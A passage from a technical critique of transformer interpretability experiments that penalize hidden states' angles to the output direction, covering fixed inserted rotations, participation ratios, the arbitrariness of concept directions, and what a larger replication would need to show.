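The same targets worked once Oskin added a fixed, untrained rotation between the two halves, so the failures don't show that orthogonal computation is harmful. The rotation is a quarter-turn in many planes at once. In each plane, it sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so every vector ends up at a right angle to its original direction. The "dense" version mixes all the coordinates, while the "sparse" version only swaps neighbouring coordinates and flips a sign.

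| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA | Perplexity | Participation ratio, layers 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| All layers toward the output | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 |
| Orthogonal half, then output half | 2 of 8 | 0.237 and 0.161 | 20.6 and 33.0 | 22 and 4 |
| The same, with a dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 |
| The same, with a sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 |

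The figures are averages over usable runs, except in the third row, which lists the two finished runs separately. The last two rows show that a model can keep its first half orthogonal to its prediction and lose almost nothing on these measures. They also make the fall in participation ratio from 24 to 14 less concerning, because the sparse rotation gave a much lower ratio than the dense one with no loss of quality.

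In the table, models forced onto the output direction reached nearly the same perplexity as models forced away from it, which is hard to reconcile with Oskin's conclusion that these transformers need to compute off that direction. The experiments support the weaker claim that models learn to compute off the output direction without being forced to, and must compute in an unusual way when forced onto it.

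The inserted rotation also allows another explanation, in which the network could refine an answer through the first half along whichever direction the rotation will turn onto the output direction. The logit lens would show nothing before the boundary and the network would satisfy the penalty, but it would be a version of Model D, the drifting model. Oskin argues against this because the best-fitting rotation explains only 0.38 of the change in the state across the boundary, but the answer may be too small a part of the state to affect that figure much. Applying the inserted rotation to the earlier states before decoding them would test this directly. If the final token appeared there, the first half would contain an early answer that the logit lens had missed.

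### The particular directions are arbitrary

Oskin trained 25 usable models with thirteen different rotations (eight dense and five sparse). Their LAMBADA accuracy ranged from 0.226 to 0.287, and no rotation did clearly better or worse than the others. Ordinary models also seem to hold the same concepts in different directions. When Oskin aligned two of them by their unembeddings, the directions for the same concepts were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about as far apart as unrelated directions would be.

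Part of this freedom follows from the architecture. In transformers whose normalization only divides by the size of the vector, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's output unchanged (*ARO*, 2026). But this also rotates the unembedding rows, so every angle to the output direction is preserved. The symmetry therefore explains why no axis is special in itself, but not why concepts should be free to move while the output directions stay fixed.

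*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) provides separate evidence for the second kind of freedom. In small models trained on bracket matching, the states from different random seeds matched closely after a rotation, and that rotation looked random. This held even when the models shared a frozen embedding and unembedding.

Oskin also chose the directions in advance. Any set of states has principal axes, along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. Oskin drew a random set of axes before training and penalized correlations between the states' coordinates along them in layers 0 to 5, while keeping the angle targets and the inserted rotation. Seven of eight runs worked. The correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along the chosen axes than along comparison axes, and the difference remained after removing the five largest directions of variation. LAMBADA accuracy was 0.265, and perplexity rose by only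 0.4.

A direction found in one model therefore need not represent the same concept in another. Prescribed axes might make models easier to compare, but Oskin's penalty only makes coordinates uncorrelated. It doesn't assign concepts to particular axes or make each axis represent a single concept.

### What a larger replication would have to show

Oskin's training experiments all use one small architecture and one set of training text. *Through the Looking Glass* isn't an independent replication, because its ordinary runs appear to come from the same set.

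The high failure rate among the ordinary runs is a bigger problem. Four of Oskin's nine ordinary runs were unusable, whereas a study Oskin cites found that about one in ten ordinary models of this size diverged early in training. A more stable training recipe might remove much of the rotation's advantage. Even with these runs, the evidence is modest. All nine runs with the rotation were usable, compared with five of the nine ordinary runs, but if both methods had the same true failure rate, all four failures would fall among the ordinary runs about 4 percent of the time.

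Averaging only the usable runs makes the comparisons even less certain. The averages show what a model can do under a penalty, but not what it usually does. Because Oskin screened runs partly by participation ratio, the selection may also affect the ratios in the table.

A replication should start with a recipe that reliably trains ordinary models of at least a billion parameters, and it should report every run. It should include tasks that need several internal steps, since LAMBADA and BLiMP might not detect that a model has less room for intermediate results. To show that models need to stay off the output direction, the replication would have to find that models forced onto that direction do worse on such tasks, and that the gap persists in larger models, unlike the gap in Yin and colleagues' experiments, which closed with size.

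It would also need a matched control. The penalties on all layers train the model both to answer early and to write that answer along the output direction. A control model could be trained to answer equally early through a fixed, rotated copy of the unembedding, which would leave the real output direction free until the end. If both models lost the same amount of quality, the loss would come from answering early. If only the model trained on the real output direction lost quality, that would be good evidence that keeping this direction clear is useful in itself.
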